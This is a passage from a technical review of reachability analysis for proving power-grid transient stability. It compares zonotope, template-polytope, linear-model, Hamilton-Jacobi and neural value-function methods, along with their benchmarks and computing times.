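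Althoff studied varying injections separately, with renewable power ramping up at buses 13 and 14. Over the five-second ramp, one generator's voltage stayed roughly between 1.088 and 1.092 per unit. The reachable set remained narrow, but the range of injections was also narrow.

### Why the computation fails at the critical clearing time

A grid's critical clearing time is the duration of the longest fault it can survive. Althoff's figure of 0.323 seconds for the 14-bus grid comes from a simulation that starts at the centre of the initial set. The figure includes 0.1 seconds before the fault, so the plant is off the grid for 0.223 seconds.

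After the same outage, some simulated trajectories from other points in the initial set return to the original steady state, while others settle at another one. The property to be proved is therefore false for this set. However, the computation diverges once the plant reconnects, instead of ending with a set that contains both outcomes.

Althoff traces this to the sensitivity of the algebraic variables, which means a very large gy⁻¹ in the formulas above. A large gy⁻¹ widens the range of voltages for a given range of angles and also multiplies eg in the linearisation error. A large k has the same effect in the example, where every guess leads to an error larger than the guess.

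The equations of this benchmark show where the sensitivity probably comes from. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, print them in full as part of a yearly competition between verification programs. The internal voltage of the largest plant's generator appears in only one of the 27 balance equations, where its coefficient is proportional to

cos δ1 + sin δ1

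This is zero when the rotor angle δ1 is 135 degrees, or 2.36 radians. At that angle the Jacobian gy is singular, so the index-1 condition fails. In Althoff's plots, the trajectories to the two steady states separate at about 2.35 radians. With the benchmark's parameters, an unloaded rotor takes about 0.22 seconds to reach this angle, which matches the length of the outage.

So the critical clearing time in this test appears to be when the model breaks down. Its equations become unrealistic even earlier, since at 2.30 radians, with the rest of the network unchanged, they require an internal voltage about 16 times normal, which no real generator could produce. The 0.323-second result is therefore poor evidence of how long a real plant could be disconnected.

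Althoff recommends finding a clearing time that holds for every initial state by starting from the simulated value and shortening the fault until the whole set returns. In the study, verification succeeded for an outage of 0.03 seconds and failed for one of 0.223 seconds, so the longest provable outage lies between the two.

### Faults and trips as switches between models

While a fault disconnects the plant, Althoff sets the plant's electrical output to zero and treats its bus as a load bus with an unknown voltage. This changes the equations, so the analysis runs three computations in sequence, using one model before and after the fault and another during it. The reachable set of the dynamic variables carries over from each computation to the next, while the program solves for the voltages again under the new equations.

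Zhou, Zhang and Yue (2020), in *Reachable Dynamics of Networked Microgrids With Large Disturbances*, generalize this with a hybrid model in which a list of events specifies when the grid switches modes. At each event, a linear map and a shift turn the last set X of the old mode into the first set of the new one, MX + m. The number of variables can therefore change, for example when a plant connects and adds its own states.

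Events at fixed times are easy to handle because every trajectory switches at the same moment. Protective relays are harder because they act when a frequency or voltage crosses a threshold. If a relay trips at 59.5 Hz and the reachable set extends from 59.4 to 59.6 Hz, the relay has tripped in part of the set but not in the rest. The program has to cut the set at the threshold and follow the two parts under different equations. Each further relay can double the number of parts, so ten relays can produce 1,024. The cut parts are also no longer zonotopes.

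In the competition's spacecraft benchmark, the craft may abort its approach at any time within a 30-minute window. Geretti and colleagues report that the tool Ariadne could not finish because the uncertain switching time produced too many trajectories and it had no way to merge them. Three other tools completed the task in 35 to 147 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues consider only events at fixed times and leave relay protection to future work. Omitting relay protection is a serious gap for a safety proof, given the role of relays in blackouts.

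### Zonotope bundles and networked microgrids

A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, but the set of states after a large disturbance need not be. A zonotope that encloses an asymmetric set may therefore be much larger than the set itself. For example, any zonotope that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area. A zonotope bundle is the intersection of several zonotopes, and this intersection need not be symmetric. Two parallelograms, for instance, can intersect in a triangle.

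The program stores a zonotope bundle as a list of zonotopes, without computing their intersection. To apply a linear map, it maps each zonotope in the list. To add two bundles, it adds every zonotope in one to every zonotope in the other, so adding two bundles of three gives a bundle of nine. The result always contains the exact sum but may be larger.

Zhou and colleagues applied bundles to networked microgrids, which are small local grids that can support one another. Almost all the power in them comes through inverters, which react so fast that the usual assumption of an instantly adjusting network is doubtful. The study therefore models the currents in lines and loads as dynamic variables too. This has a useful side effect. Let i be the vector of all these currents and v the bus voltages. The currents at each bus must sum to zero at all times, and their rates of change depend on the voltages:

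Bi = 0

di/dt = Av + h

If BA is invertible, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives v = −(BA)⁻¹ Bh. This eliminates the algebraic variables without approximation, leaving only differential equations.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two forms on a single microgrid whose sources could vary by 20%. With algebraic equations, the computed set diverged after 5 seconds even without a fault, although the microgrid was stable. When 30% of the load tripped at 0.5 seconds, it diverged after 1 second. They attribute this to errors that build up as the algorithm passes sets back and forth between the dynamic and algebraic variables. With differential equations and bundles, the set stayed bounded in both cases. Plain zonotopes failed in the load-trip case even with differential equations, so the bundles were also needed.

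Algebraic equations can still work in other cases. Althoff used them without trouble for five seconds on the 14-bus grid, but with far less uncertainty and much slower machines.

The largest test had four microgrids with five sources, 28 loads and 98 dynamic variables. Its disturbances included a 0.1-second short circuit and a source that disconnected for half a second. In each case the computed set contained all the simulated trajectories and stayed close to them. With deliberately unstable droop settings, the set grew with the oscillations, so a growing set is not always a sign of conservatism.

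The time step required less care than in simulation. Too long a step made the simulated frequency dip inaccurate, which could hide a violation, but only widened the reachable set. Computing the set for one second of model time took less time than running 30 random simulations.

### Benchmarks and tools

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on grids they chose. To make methods comparable, Althoff published benchmarks in 2022 with 35 grid models and 51 specifications. The benchmarks cover three kinds of question. In the table, R(t) is the reachable set at time t.

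| Type | What a tool must prove | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient stability | R(t) is inside the initial set at some time after the fault clears | Largest plant lost for 0.03 s, 30-bus grid | 405 s |
| Region of attraction | R(t) is inside a given set that no trajectory can leave | One generator tied to a large grid | 6.9 s |
| Robustness | R(t) stays inside the set of acceptable states up to a time horizon | Uncertain injections at two buses, 14-bus grid | 207 s |

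For transient stability, the reachable set must also still be inside the initial set when the fault begins. Otherwise the test would require the grid to return to a set that it leaves even without a fault.

The robustness benchmark is the closest to what a grid operator would want to know, but its example checks rather little. It requires speeds within 0.25 Hz of nominal, turbine outputs within 0.03 per unit and rotor angles within π radians of their starting values. The angle limit is very loose, and no bus voltage has a limit, although the model includes every bus voltage.

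Althoff solved all three examples with CORA, a reachability toolbox for MATLAB that he helped develop. In 2025, the competition included the 14-bus fault from his earlier study under the name TSPS25, but with an initial range of rotor angles twice as wide. TSPS25 was the competition's first problem with algebraic equations.

Of the five tools that took part, only CORA solved it, in 311 seconds. Geretti and colleagues report that it used a time step of 0.001 seconds during the fault, 0.005 seconds before and after it, and 0.02 seconds from the two-second mark on, for a total of 574 steps over the full five seconds. The maximum zonotope order was 400, so a set in 15 dimensions could have up to 6,000 segment vectors. An order of 20 was enough for a ten-dimensional traffic problem in the same competition.

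The other tools failed for different reasons. JuliaReach had no method for algebraic equations, and Ariadne could handle them only if each algebraic variable had an explicit formula, which power-flow equations do not provide. DynIbex accepts such models, but with this many variables it was too slow to reach the end of the horizon with enough precision. KeYmaera X is a symbolic theorem prover, and the system's size challenged its arithmetic solvers.

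An independent evaluation reran the competition's computations and confirmed the results, but rerunning a program also repeats any error in its method. No second tool has confirmed the 2025 result on this problem. The tools also meet different standards of proof. Geretti and colleagues describe Ariadne and DynIbex as accounting for arithmetic rounding errors, and mention no such feature for CORA. These errors are tiny compared with the margins in these examples, but a strict proof would have to include them. The number of competing tools is growing slowly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) lists six, with PRoTECT as the newcomer.

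## Reaching larger networks: decomposition, linear models and interval bounds

National grids have thousands of buses, compared with 14 or 30 in the proofs so far. Under the O(n⁵) bound, a grid with ten times as many variables as the 30-bus benchmark could take 100,000 times as long, or about 16 years instead of the 5,002 seconds Althoff needed. Measured times grow more slowly. The 30-bus grid took 3.3 times as long as the 14-bus grid, whereas the bound allows a 21-fold increase because the number of variables rises from 42 to 77. If that trend continued, the grid with ten times as many variables would take about five days. This is still too slow for grid operators, who according to Althoff repeat their simulations every 10 to 30 minutes as new measurements arrive.

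Researchers have reduced the computation by splitting up the network, fixing the shape of the reachable set in advance, or replacing the grid equations with a linear model. Some of these simplifications make the set looser, and others weaken the guarantee.

### Splitting the network

A natural first step is to cut the grid along transmission lines and compute a reachable set for each part. If the computation grows as n⁵, a part half the size needs 1/32 as much, and the parts can run in parallel. However, each part needs the voltages and angles at the far ends of the cut lines, which depend on the other part. Althoff's algorithm handles this circular dependence by assuming a range for these values and then checking it, as it does for the linearisation error.

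The result is a valid over-approximation, but this split made the reachable set of the 14-bus system explode after 0.27 seconds, which was 0.14 seconds after the disconnected plant returned. The false oscillations arise because the program pairs every state of one part with every state of the other when it combines them.

Suppose two generators on opposite sides of a cut swing together, each by up to 0.1 radians. The angle between them and the power on the line hardly change. The combined set, however, also includes states where one rotor is at 0.1 radians and the other is at −0.1. With a reactance of 0.2 per unit between them, this difference drives about 1 per unit of power, or 40% of what the conventional plants in the 14-bus grid produce. No real trajectory contains this flow, but in the computation it pushes the rotors further apart, which allows an even larger false flow in the next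 step.

Althoff therefore tried a second option, which keeps the whole grid in the linear part of each step and splits only the calculation of the linearisation error. The linear model still contains both rotors, so it preserves the correlations between them. Only the error term loses these correlations, and it is small compared with the reachable set. For most variables, the extra width of the set was visible only after zooming in on the plots.

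This saves a lot of time because the error calculation takes up about 90% of the original run. On the 30-bus grid, the run time fell from 5,002 seconds to 2,025 with two parts and 1,428 with four, using four processor cores. The four-part run took slightly less time than the undivided 14-bus run. In every case the set returned to the initial set after 4.4 seconds of model time, so the split did not delay the proof. Splitting the error does not shorten the remaining tenth of the original run, about 500 seconds, so it could make this case at most about ten times faster.

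Simulating all 2¹⁸ corners of the 30-bus initial set would take 393,216 seconds, or four and a half days. Althoff describes reachability analysis as around 100 times faster, and the listed times give a factor of 79 without splitting and 275 with four parts. This comparison overstates the advantage of reachability analysis, since no operator would simulate every corner. In the 1,428 seconds the four-part analysis takes, an operator could run about 950 simulations, which would prove nothing about the untried states but might well reveal a serious problem.

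### One subsystem per generator

Althoff assumes that someone has already chosen sensible places to cut the grid. Elguindy (2017), in *Control and Stability of Power Systems using Reachability Analysis*, criticises this assumption and makes each generating unit and its bus a separate subsystem. The program first solves the equations of the whole network with Newton's method. It then places an interval around the voltage solution at each bus and computes each unit's reachable set while the voltage varies within that interval. Each unit has only a few dynamic variables, however large the grid is, and the reachable sets of all the units can be computed in parallel.

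Elguindy reports using this method to prove transient stability for systems with more than 100 state variables. Without decomposition, the algorithm took about 20 minutes on a nine-bus grid with 35 state variables.

The method only partly preserves the correlation between machines. Elguindy argues that it does so because the voltage intervals include the machines' effects on one another through the network. The intervals do cover every interaction that can occur, as a valid proof requires. But the program again pairs every state of one machine with every state of the others, so the combined set also contains combinations that cannot occur. How much harm these combinations do depends on how narrow the voltage intervals stay.

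This division would suit learned controllers that use only local measurements, like the frequency controllers of Cui and colleagues. Each neural network would belong to a single subsystem, so the program would need to enclose only one network at a time.

### Exchanging sets between microgrids

Splitting a network can also protect privacy, since the owner of a microgrid may not want to share its full model. In *Distributed Formal Analysis for Power Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), each subsystem computes its own reachable set and sends its neighbours only its boundary values. The neighbours use these values to recompute their sets, then send back their own boundary values. This repeats until the values hardly change or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds.

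They tested the method on six connected microgrids cut off from the main grid. An ordinary power-flow calculation took 10 rounds to converge with two subsystems and 15 with four. The first round for one subsystem took 0.05 seconds with two subsystems and 0.03 seconds with four. If every round took that long, the totals would be 0.5 and 0.45 seconds, so the additional rounds would cancel most of the gain from smaller subsystems.

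Li and colleagues then computed reachable sets over 1.5 seconds, with the output of one microgrid varying by up to 12%. The sets from two subsystems matched those from the undivided calculation, but took slightly longer to compute because of the data exchange. The researchers expect the distributed method to be faster on large grids, where the n⁵ term dominates, but this test was too small to show that. The test also included no fault, so it doesn't show whether exchanging sets would have prevented the explosion in the 14-bus grid.

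The guarantee is also weaker than Althoff's. The published equations linearise each subsystem at every step but omit the linearisation error, so as written they do not bound the nonlinear model. The stopping rule also accepts boundary values that have almost stopped changing, even if they lie slightly outside the range assumed for them in neighbouring subsystems. Althoff's check requires them to lie inside that range.

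With variations of 20% and 30%, the sets grew rapidly. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the microgrids become less stable, but a loose computation could also cause such growth.

### A fixed number of moving faces

A template polytope avoids the growing list of segment vectors in a zonotope, because it has a fixed number of flat faces:

{ x : ai · x ≤ bi for i = 1, …, m }

The vector ai gives the direction of face i, and bi determines how far out the face lies. The program chooses the directions by a fixed rule and only has to compute the distances. A box is the simplest template, with two faces per variable.

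Lee and Turitsyn (2017), in *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment*, applied such templates to grids. In each time step Δt, the program finds how far out the dynamics can carry any state in the current polytope:

new bi = maximum of ai · (x + Δt f(x, y))

The maximum is over all x in the current polytope and all y that satisfy the network equations. It is hard to find exactly because those equations contain sines and products. Lee and Turitsyn replace each sine or product with a region that contains it and is bounded by straight lines. The problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly even with many variables. The region includes some values that the original function cannot take, so the new polytope can be too large but not too small. Each face has its own linear programme, and these can be solved in parallel.

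The number of faces depends on how the grid swings. Near equilibrium, its motion is a combination of modes, patterns that each decay or oscillate at their own rate. A mode that only decays needs two faces. For an oscillating mode, suppose that the state circles the equilibrium at a rate ω while its distance from it decays at a rate |σ|. Enclose it in a regular polygon with m sides, each at a distance r from the centre. At the middle of a side, the state moves inward at a speed of |σ|r. At a corner, which is r tan(π/m) further along, the rotation adds an outward speed of up to ωr tan(π/m). Every state on the boundary therefore moves inward only if

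tan(π/m) < |σ|/ω

For a square, tan 45° is 1, so the swing would have to decay faster than it rotates. This also explains why boxes fail for grids. In Lee and Turitsyn's two-bus example, |σ| is 0.153 and ω is 0.433 per second, and ten faces are enough. A generator connected to a large grid in Althoff's benchmarks has less damping relative to its swings and would need about 50 faces. For a given level of damping, the total number of faces grows only linearly with the number of dynamic variables.

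Faces with fixed directions cause some wrapping as the set turns, so Lee and Turitsyn use two copies of the template. One stays fixed, which ensures the set can shrink near equilibrium. The other turns with the linearised motion at every step and follows the set more closely. The computation succeeds when the polytope fits inside a scaled-down template that no trajectory can leave. The proof of stability therefore extends beyond the last step. If the range of an angle in one of the sines exceeds 90 degrees, the program stops without a result.

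Analyzing 25 seconds of the 14-bus grid's behavior took 178 seconds of computation, and analyzing 15 seconds of the 39-bus grid's took 424. Finding the region that no trajectory can leave took another 30 seconds for the 14-bus grid and 231 for the 39-bus grid. These runs cover longer periods than Althoff's and take less time, but the problem is easier because only the initial state is uncertain and the loads draw a constant current, which makes the network equations linear in the voltages and currents.

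A more serious weakness is the time step of 0.1 seconds. The formula x + Δt f(x, y), Euler's method, holds the rate of change constant during each step, and the analysis does not bound the resulting error. With this step, an undamped swing of one cycle per second would appear to grow by 18% per step. The error is small for the two-bus generator, which swings only about once every 15 seconds, but many generators swing much faster.

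Lee and Turitsyn suggest an implicit version of Euler's method, which might allow longer steps. This version would make the same undamped swing appear to shrink by 15% per step, so the computed set could miss states that the generator reaches. With either version, the certificate covers the discrete-time model, not the original differential equations.

### Bounding a linear model one mode at a time

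Much larger savings are possible if the model is linear from the start. Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, model a grid with conventional generators and two kinds of inverter. Grid-forming inverters set their own frequency and follow an equation like the swing equation. Grid-following inverters measure the grid's frequency and adjust their power in proportion to it. The model uses the DC power-flow approximation and estimates the frequency at each grid-following inverter as a weighted combination of the frequencies at the generators and grid-forming inverters. Eliminating the algebraic variables gives

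dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The inputs u are the loads and power setpoints, each within a known interval. The real Jordan transformation, a change of coordinates, then separates the system into modes that do not affect one another.

The modes that do not oscillate are monotone, so two trajectories bound each one. In one trajectory, every input takes the value that pushes the mode lowest, and in the other, the value that pushes it highest.

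Each oscillating mode has two coordinates, and the method encloses them in a disc around the origin (the paper calls it a ball). Rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin, so only the decay rate and the inputs affect the radius:

ρ(t) = e^(αt) r1 + r2 (1 − e^(αt)) / (−α)

Here α is the mode's (negative) decay rate, r1 bounds the initial distance from the origin, and r2 bounds the strength of the inputs. The first term shrinks with time, while the second grows towards r2/|α|. A single number therefore replaces the many faces of a polygon, and the program can compute it directly for any time.

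The disc must allow for inputs that push in time with the swing, so it is too pessimistic for a load that changes once and then stays constant. Suppose a mode with α = −0.5 and r2 = 0.2 swings once per second and starts at the origin. The disc's radius grows towards 0.4, but under a constant push the mode settles at most 0.032 from the origin.

For such one-time changes, Ajeyemi and colleagues compute a second tube. A constant input moves the equilibrium to −A⁻¹Bu, and the distance from this new equilibrium then simply decays. The second tube adds this shrinking deviation to the range of possible equilibria. Since both tubes contain the true trajectory, so does their intersection. In the example, the bounds are:

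| Time after the change | First tube | Second tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| 1 s | 0.157 | 0.051 |
| 6 s | 0.380 | 0.033 |

The first tube is tighter for about 0.3 seconds, and the second is tighter after that. The second tube is valid only if the input stays constant after the change, so it does not cover wind power that keeps fluctuating.

Ajeyemi and colleagues tested the method on a modified 39-bus grid with five conventional generators, four grid-forming inverters and one grid-following inverter. In one case, the load rose by 180 to 220 MW at one bus and by 135 to 165 MW at another. Computing the tube for six seconds of model time took 0.096 seconds. Thirty electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulations, which include fast network and converter dynamics, took 384 seconds, and their trajectories stayed largely within the tube.

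The method is therefore about 4,000 times faster than the EMT simulations, but most of this gain comes from the simpler model. Thirty simulations of the linear model took 0.38 seconds, so simplifying the model makes the computation about 1,000 times faster, and computing a set instead of 30 trajectories adds a further factor of four. The set computation is still worthwhile because it bounds every trajectory of the linear model in less time than 30 simulations take.

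The bound applies only to the linearised model, not to the nonlinear grid, because it does not account for linearisation error. The method also cannot be used to prove properties about voltage limits or transient stability, because it relies on the DC approximation.

A neural controller cannot be included directly in the matrix A either, because it is not linear. An analyst could treat its commands as uncertain power setpoints within an interval. This would be valid for the linear model, but it would ignore how the controller responds to frequency, which is the main reason to install it. The second tube would no longer apply, because the commands keep changing.

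### Measuring distance without building the set

Sometimes the analyst does not need the whole reachable set. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (Albustami, Taha and Kazma, 2026) studies whether controls with limited power can bring a grid to a target state within ten seconds. Here the reachable set contains the states that the controls can achieve, so a larger set is better. The paper defines a margin δ, which is zero if the target lies in the set and minus the target's distance from the set otherwise.

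The calculation uses the support function h(y), which measures how far a set extends in the direction y. Let ξ be the target minus the state that the grid would reach without control, and let h describe the changes that the controls can make. Then

δ = minimum of h(y) − y · ξ, over all y of length at most 1

If the controls can shift the frequency by at most 0.3 Hz and the target requires a shift of 0.5 Hz, the margin is −0.2 Hz. For a linear model, the program can find h(y) without constructing the reachable set, by adding up the most that each control could contribute in the direction y at each moment.

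Albustami and colleagues applied this to linearised DAE models with up to 200 buses and 694 variables. For the 200-bus grid, their reference method took 18 seconds on average in one set of runs and 1.8 seconds in another. They also tried CORA, which took 13 seconds on a nine-bus grid and failed on the 39-bus and 200-bus grids. This is weak evidence against zonotopes in general, because CORA's automatic settings produced sets with up to 34,057 segment vectors in 12 dimensions, an order of more than 2,800, whereas the 14-bus competition run capped the order at 400. Albustami and colleagues note that the result depends strongly on such settings.

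They also found that the margins worsen as load and the share of renewable power rise, partly because they set tighter limits on the controls in those cases.

A negative margin proves that the controls cannot reach the target in the linear model, but it does not show whether disturbances could push the grid past a limit. Computing the support function for disturbances instead of controls, with y along the frequency axis, would give the highest frequency that any allowed disturbance could cause at a chosen time. For a linear model, this bound is exact apart from numerical error.

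The table shows, for each method, the largest test for which the studies give a time or a comparison. The computers and disturbances differ, so only large differences in time are meaningful. The two methods that start from a linear model are the fastest for the size of the network. The runs that cover the full nonlinear equations go no higher than 30 buses.

| Method | Model | Largest system | Horizon | Computing time | Covers the nonlinear model? |
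|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, whole grid (Althoff) | Nonlinear DAE | 30 buses, 77 variables | 4.4 s | 5,002 s | Yes |
| Zonotopes, error split into four parts (Althoff) | Nonlinear DAE | 30 buses, 77 variables | 4.4 s | 1,428 s | Yes |
| Zonotopes, distributed (Li and colleagues) | DAE, linearised at each step | Six microgrids | 1.5 s | Slightly more than undivided | Not as published |
| Template polytopes (Lee and Turitsyn) | Nonlinear DAE in steps of 0.1 s | 39 buses | 15 s | 424 s | Only in discrete steps |
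| Jordan transformation (Ajeyemi and colleagues) | Linear differential equations | 39 buses, 22 dynamic variables | 6 s | 0.096 s | No |
| Reachability margin (Albustami and colleagues) | Linearised DAE | 200 buses, 694 variables | 10 s | 1.8 to 18 s | No |

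## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and its dimension limit

The methods so far start from a chosen set of initial states and compute where the grid can go. If the result is unsafe, an engineer has to pick a smaller initial set and try again. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the unsafe states and finds every state from which a controller can avoid them, whatever the disturbance. It needs no linearisation, and its sets can have any shape. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

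### The value function

Let l(x) be a function that is positive while the state x is within all limits and zero or negative otherwise. For a frequency limit of 0.5 Hz either side of nominal, l could be 0.5 minus the size of the deviation. The value function is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and the horizon T, under the best control u and the worst disturbance d:

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l(x(s)) for s from t to T

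If V is 0.1, some control keeps the frequency at least 0.1 Hz inside its limits until T. If V is zero or negative, no control can rule out a violation. The zero level set, where V = 0, therefore separates the states that a controller can keep safe from those it cannot.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the equation for V in this form:

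min { ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and the gradient ∇V points towards safer states. In H, the control and disturbance oppose each other, one raising V and the other lowering it. A program starts from V = l at time T and steps backward in time.

A positive V is enough for safety because V never falls along a trajectory under the control that attains the maximum. Its rate of change there is at least ∂V/∂t + H, which the equation requires to be zero or more. The equation also requires l to be at least V, so l stays positive. This argument uses only these two inequalities, so any function that satisfies them and equals l at time T gives a valid safe region, though perhaps a smaller one than necessary.

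### One generator tied to a strong grid

Koo, Qin and colleagues (2009), in *Reachability Computation for Power System Transient Stability*, studied a single generator in scaled units. With a control u and an uncertain injection d added, their equations are

dδ/dt = ω

dω/dt = P + u + d − b sin δ − kω

with P = 0.2, b = 0.7 and damping k = 0.05. The rotor rests at an angle of 0.29 radians. Let the unsafe states be those in which the angle has reached half a turn from zero in either direction. If u can be at most U in size and d at most D, then

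H = ω ∂V/∂δ + (P − b sin δ − kω) ∂V/∂ω + (U − D) |∂V/∂ω|

Both players use their full range, so only the difference between U and D matters. A battery that can inject or absorb 0.1 can therefore cancel an uncertainty of 0.1.

Without a controller, the safe region for one forward swing follows from an energy calculation. If damping is ignored, which errs on the safe side here, the worst disturbance during the swing is a constant push of D. The rotor turns back if it runs out of kinetic energy before the angle δu, beyond which b sin δ is less than P + D:

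ω²/2 < b (cos δ − cos δu) − (P + D)(δu − δ)

| Uncertainty in injection | Largest safe speed at an angle of 0.29 | Largest safe angle at rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 2.85 (163°) |
| ±0.1 | 1.08 | 2.70 (155°) |
| ±0.2 | 0.83 | 2.53 (145°) |

Over a longer horizon the region shrinks much more, because the disturbance can change sign each time the rotor reverses direction. Per radian travelled, the disturbance adds energy D and damping removes k times the speed. For swings that stay in step, the speed averaged over the angle is at most about 0.9, so damping removes at most about 0.045 per radian. If the injection can vary by more than roughly 0.05 either way, it can eventually drive even a rotor at rest out of step. With an uncertainty of ±0.1, the safe region is therefore empty for an unlimited horizon, although it is large for a single swing.

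### What the early power-system studies computed

According to El-Guindy, Althoff and Chen, the first applications of reachability analysis to transient stability used this backward approach. In *An application of reachable set analysis in power system transient stability assessment*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2005) obtained a grid's stability region as the backward reachable set of its equilibrium. Most of these studies included no disturbance, so V only had to represent which states lead to a target.

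Koo and colleagues started from a small disc around the equilibrium and expanded it backward in time until it stopped growing. The resulting region was larger than the one from a classical energy estimate, and much of the difference is due to damping, which the energy estimate leaves out (D = 0 in the formula above).

They also modelled a fault that takes out one of two parallel lines, which halves b until the line reconnects. At an angle of 0.29, the energy formula then gives a largest safe speed of 0.59 instead of 1.29. Their computed safe region shrank towards the safe region for a single line as the reconnection delay grew from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. Susuki, Koo and colleagues used the same method in *A Hybrid System Approach to the Analysis and Design of Power Grid* to choose when to reconnect the line, and also treated a case with two generators.

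Later work added control. *Reachability-based Control Synthesis for Power System Stability* (2016) computed the states from which two areas can recover if a direct-current link between them responds optimally. Zhang and colleagues also list studies of voltage stability and of when to shut down wind turbines in an emergency.

Koo and colleagues computed a stability region with a visible error at its edge, which they attribute mainly to the grid spacing. The solution converges to the exact one as the grid gets finer. At any given spacing, however, the computed region may include unsafe states, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the error.

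### Why the grid of points runs out

The standard numerical method stores V on a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per axis, two state variables require 10⁴ values, four require 10⁸ and six require 10¹². At eight bytes per value, this is 80 kilobytes, 800 megabytes and 8 terabytes. Each generator contributes at least an angle and a speed, so six variables cover about three generators. Althoff's 14-bus benchmark has 15 dynamic variables and would need 10³⁰ values.

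In 2020, Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at four state variables. Jang and Xiao (2026) put it at six in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*.

Faster hardware raises the dimension limit surprisingly little. Koo and colleagues needed about two hours for roughly 16,000 points, whereas Lin and colleagues solved a different problem with about a million points in under two seconds on a graphics processor. That is about 200,000 times as many points per second, but at 100 points per axis it allows fewer than three more state variables.

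### Occupation measures and invariant sets

Polynomials can describe a region with far fewer numbers than a grid of points. *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems via Occupation Measures* (Josz, Molzahn and colleagues, 2018) uses them to approximate the region of attraction, the set of states that return to equilibrium. The method relies on occupation measures, which record how long trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The nonlinear dynamics become a linear constraint on these measures, so finding the region becomes an infinite-dimensional linear optimisation problem. A series of finite-dimensional problems approximates this problem using polynomials of increasing degree.

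The method gives an outer region that contains every state that returns to a small ball around the equilibrium by a set time. Applying it to the states that do not return gives an inner region. An operator can then check a state by the sign of a polynomial, and needs to simulate only the states between the two regions. Grid solutions do not give this two-sided bound.

Josz and colleagues tested this on three generators, with one as the reference for angles. The four state variables become six once sines and cosines replace the angles. A polynomial of degree ten in six variables has up to 8,008 coefficients, compared with 10⁸ points on a four-dimensional grid. For ten generators, a polynomial of the same degree would have 27 variables and up to 348 million coefficients. The study also includes no control or disturbance, so its results don't cover uncertain injections.

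A region of attraction computed this way depends on the chosen target and arrival time. *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* (2018) avoids both choices by using occupation measures to approximate the largest invariant set (one that no trajectory leaves). The test case is again a single generator.

Aschenbruck, Esterhuizen and Streif (2021), in *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Grids*, compute invariant sets for larger networks by treating each generator or load separately. The angles of its neighbours become disturbances that may vary freely within their limits. Each node then has only one or two state variables, however large the grid is, and two sets describe it:

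- The robust invariant set contains the states that stay within the limits for every disturbance.
- The admissible set contains the states that stay within the limits for at least one disturbance.

If every node is in its robust invariant set, the power grid is safe, because each node keeps its angle within the limits that its neighbours assume. If any node is outside its admissible set, the grid is unsafe, because nothing its neighbours do within their limits can keep that node safe. All other states are either "potentially safe" or undecided. This method can therefore prove a state unsafe, which a zonotope over-approximation cannot. For nodes with two state variables, Aschenbruck and colleagues trace the set boundaries by integrating single trajectories backward from the limits, without a grid of points.

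As in Althoff's split of the 14-bus grid, the weakness is that real neighbours do not move freely. In the single-generator example, if the angle at the far end of the line could vary by 0.2 radians, the power on the line would vary by up to about 0.14. Light damping cannot absorb that much, so the robust invariant set would be empty.

### Neural value functions

A neural network can replace the grid of points. The best-known method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states and times. Memory no longer grows exponentially with dimension, but the trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. If its V is too high, it labels some unsafe states as safe.

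*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured DeepReach's error on aircraft collision problems with known exact solutions. On the six-state version, DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and its V was too high at about half of all states. Jang and Xiao show that the error is partly systematic. For problems without disturbance, a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere can lie above the true V, but never below it.

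Both groups therefore train the network to satisfy the inequalities in the safety argument instead of equality. Givens and colleagues build the network's output so that V can never exceed l, and penalise the network unless ∂V/∂t + H is at least a small margin ε. Further penalties keep the network from labelling every state unsafe. On the six-state problem, the share of unsafe states labelled safe fell to 0.06%, while the share of safe states labelled unsafe rose from 0.32% to 0.65%.

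They prove that the exact solution of this modified problem is conservative, lying below the true V by at most ε times the remaining time. The proof does not cover the trained network, which can still violate the inequalities. They therefore sampled 200,000 points to obtain a bound on the network's errors that holds on 99% of the sampled space with 99.9% confidence. Lin and Bansal (2023) developed this kind of statistical guarantee in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. It is weaker than a certificate because a worst-case disturbance may push the system into the remaining 1%.

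*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) handled the highest-dimensional systems. It divides the time horizon into slices and trains one network per slice, working backward. Without the networks' approximation, this scheme converges to the true V as the steps shrink, but the trained networks again add errors.

A formal guarantee requires checking the inequalities at every state. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this with an exact solver and retrains the network on any counterexample the solver finds. The computation required for the check typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the dimension limit returns. In the paper's experiments, checking a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours.

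In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of checks by searching for whole regions of counterexamples. The regions they proved safe covered 45% to 97% of the states that were safe in simulation. The proof applies to a neural model of the dynamics, so it holds for the real system only if the model matches that system.

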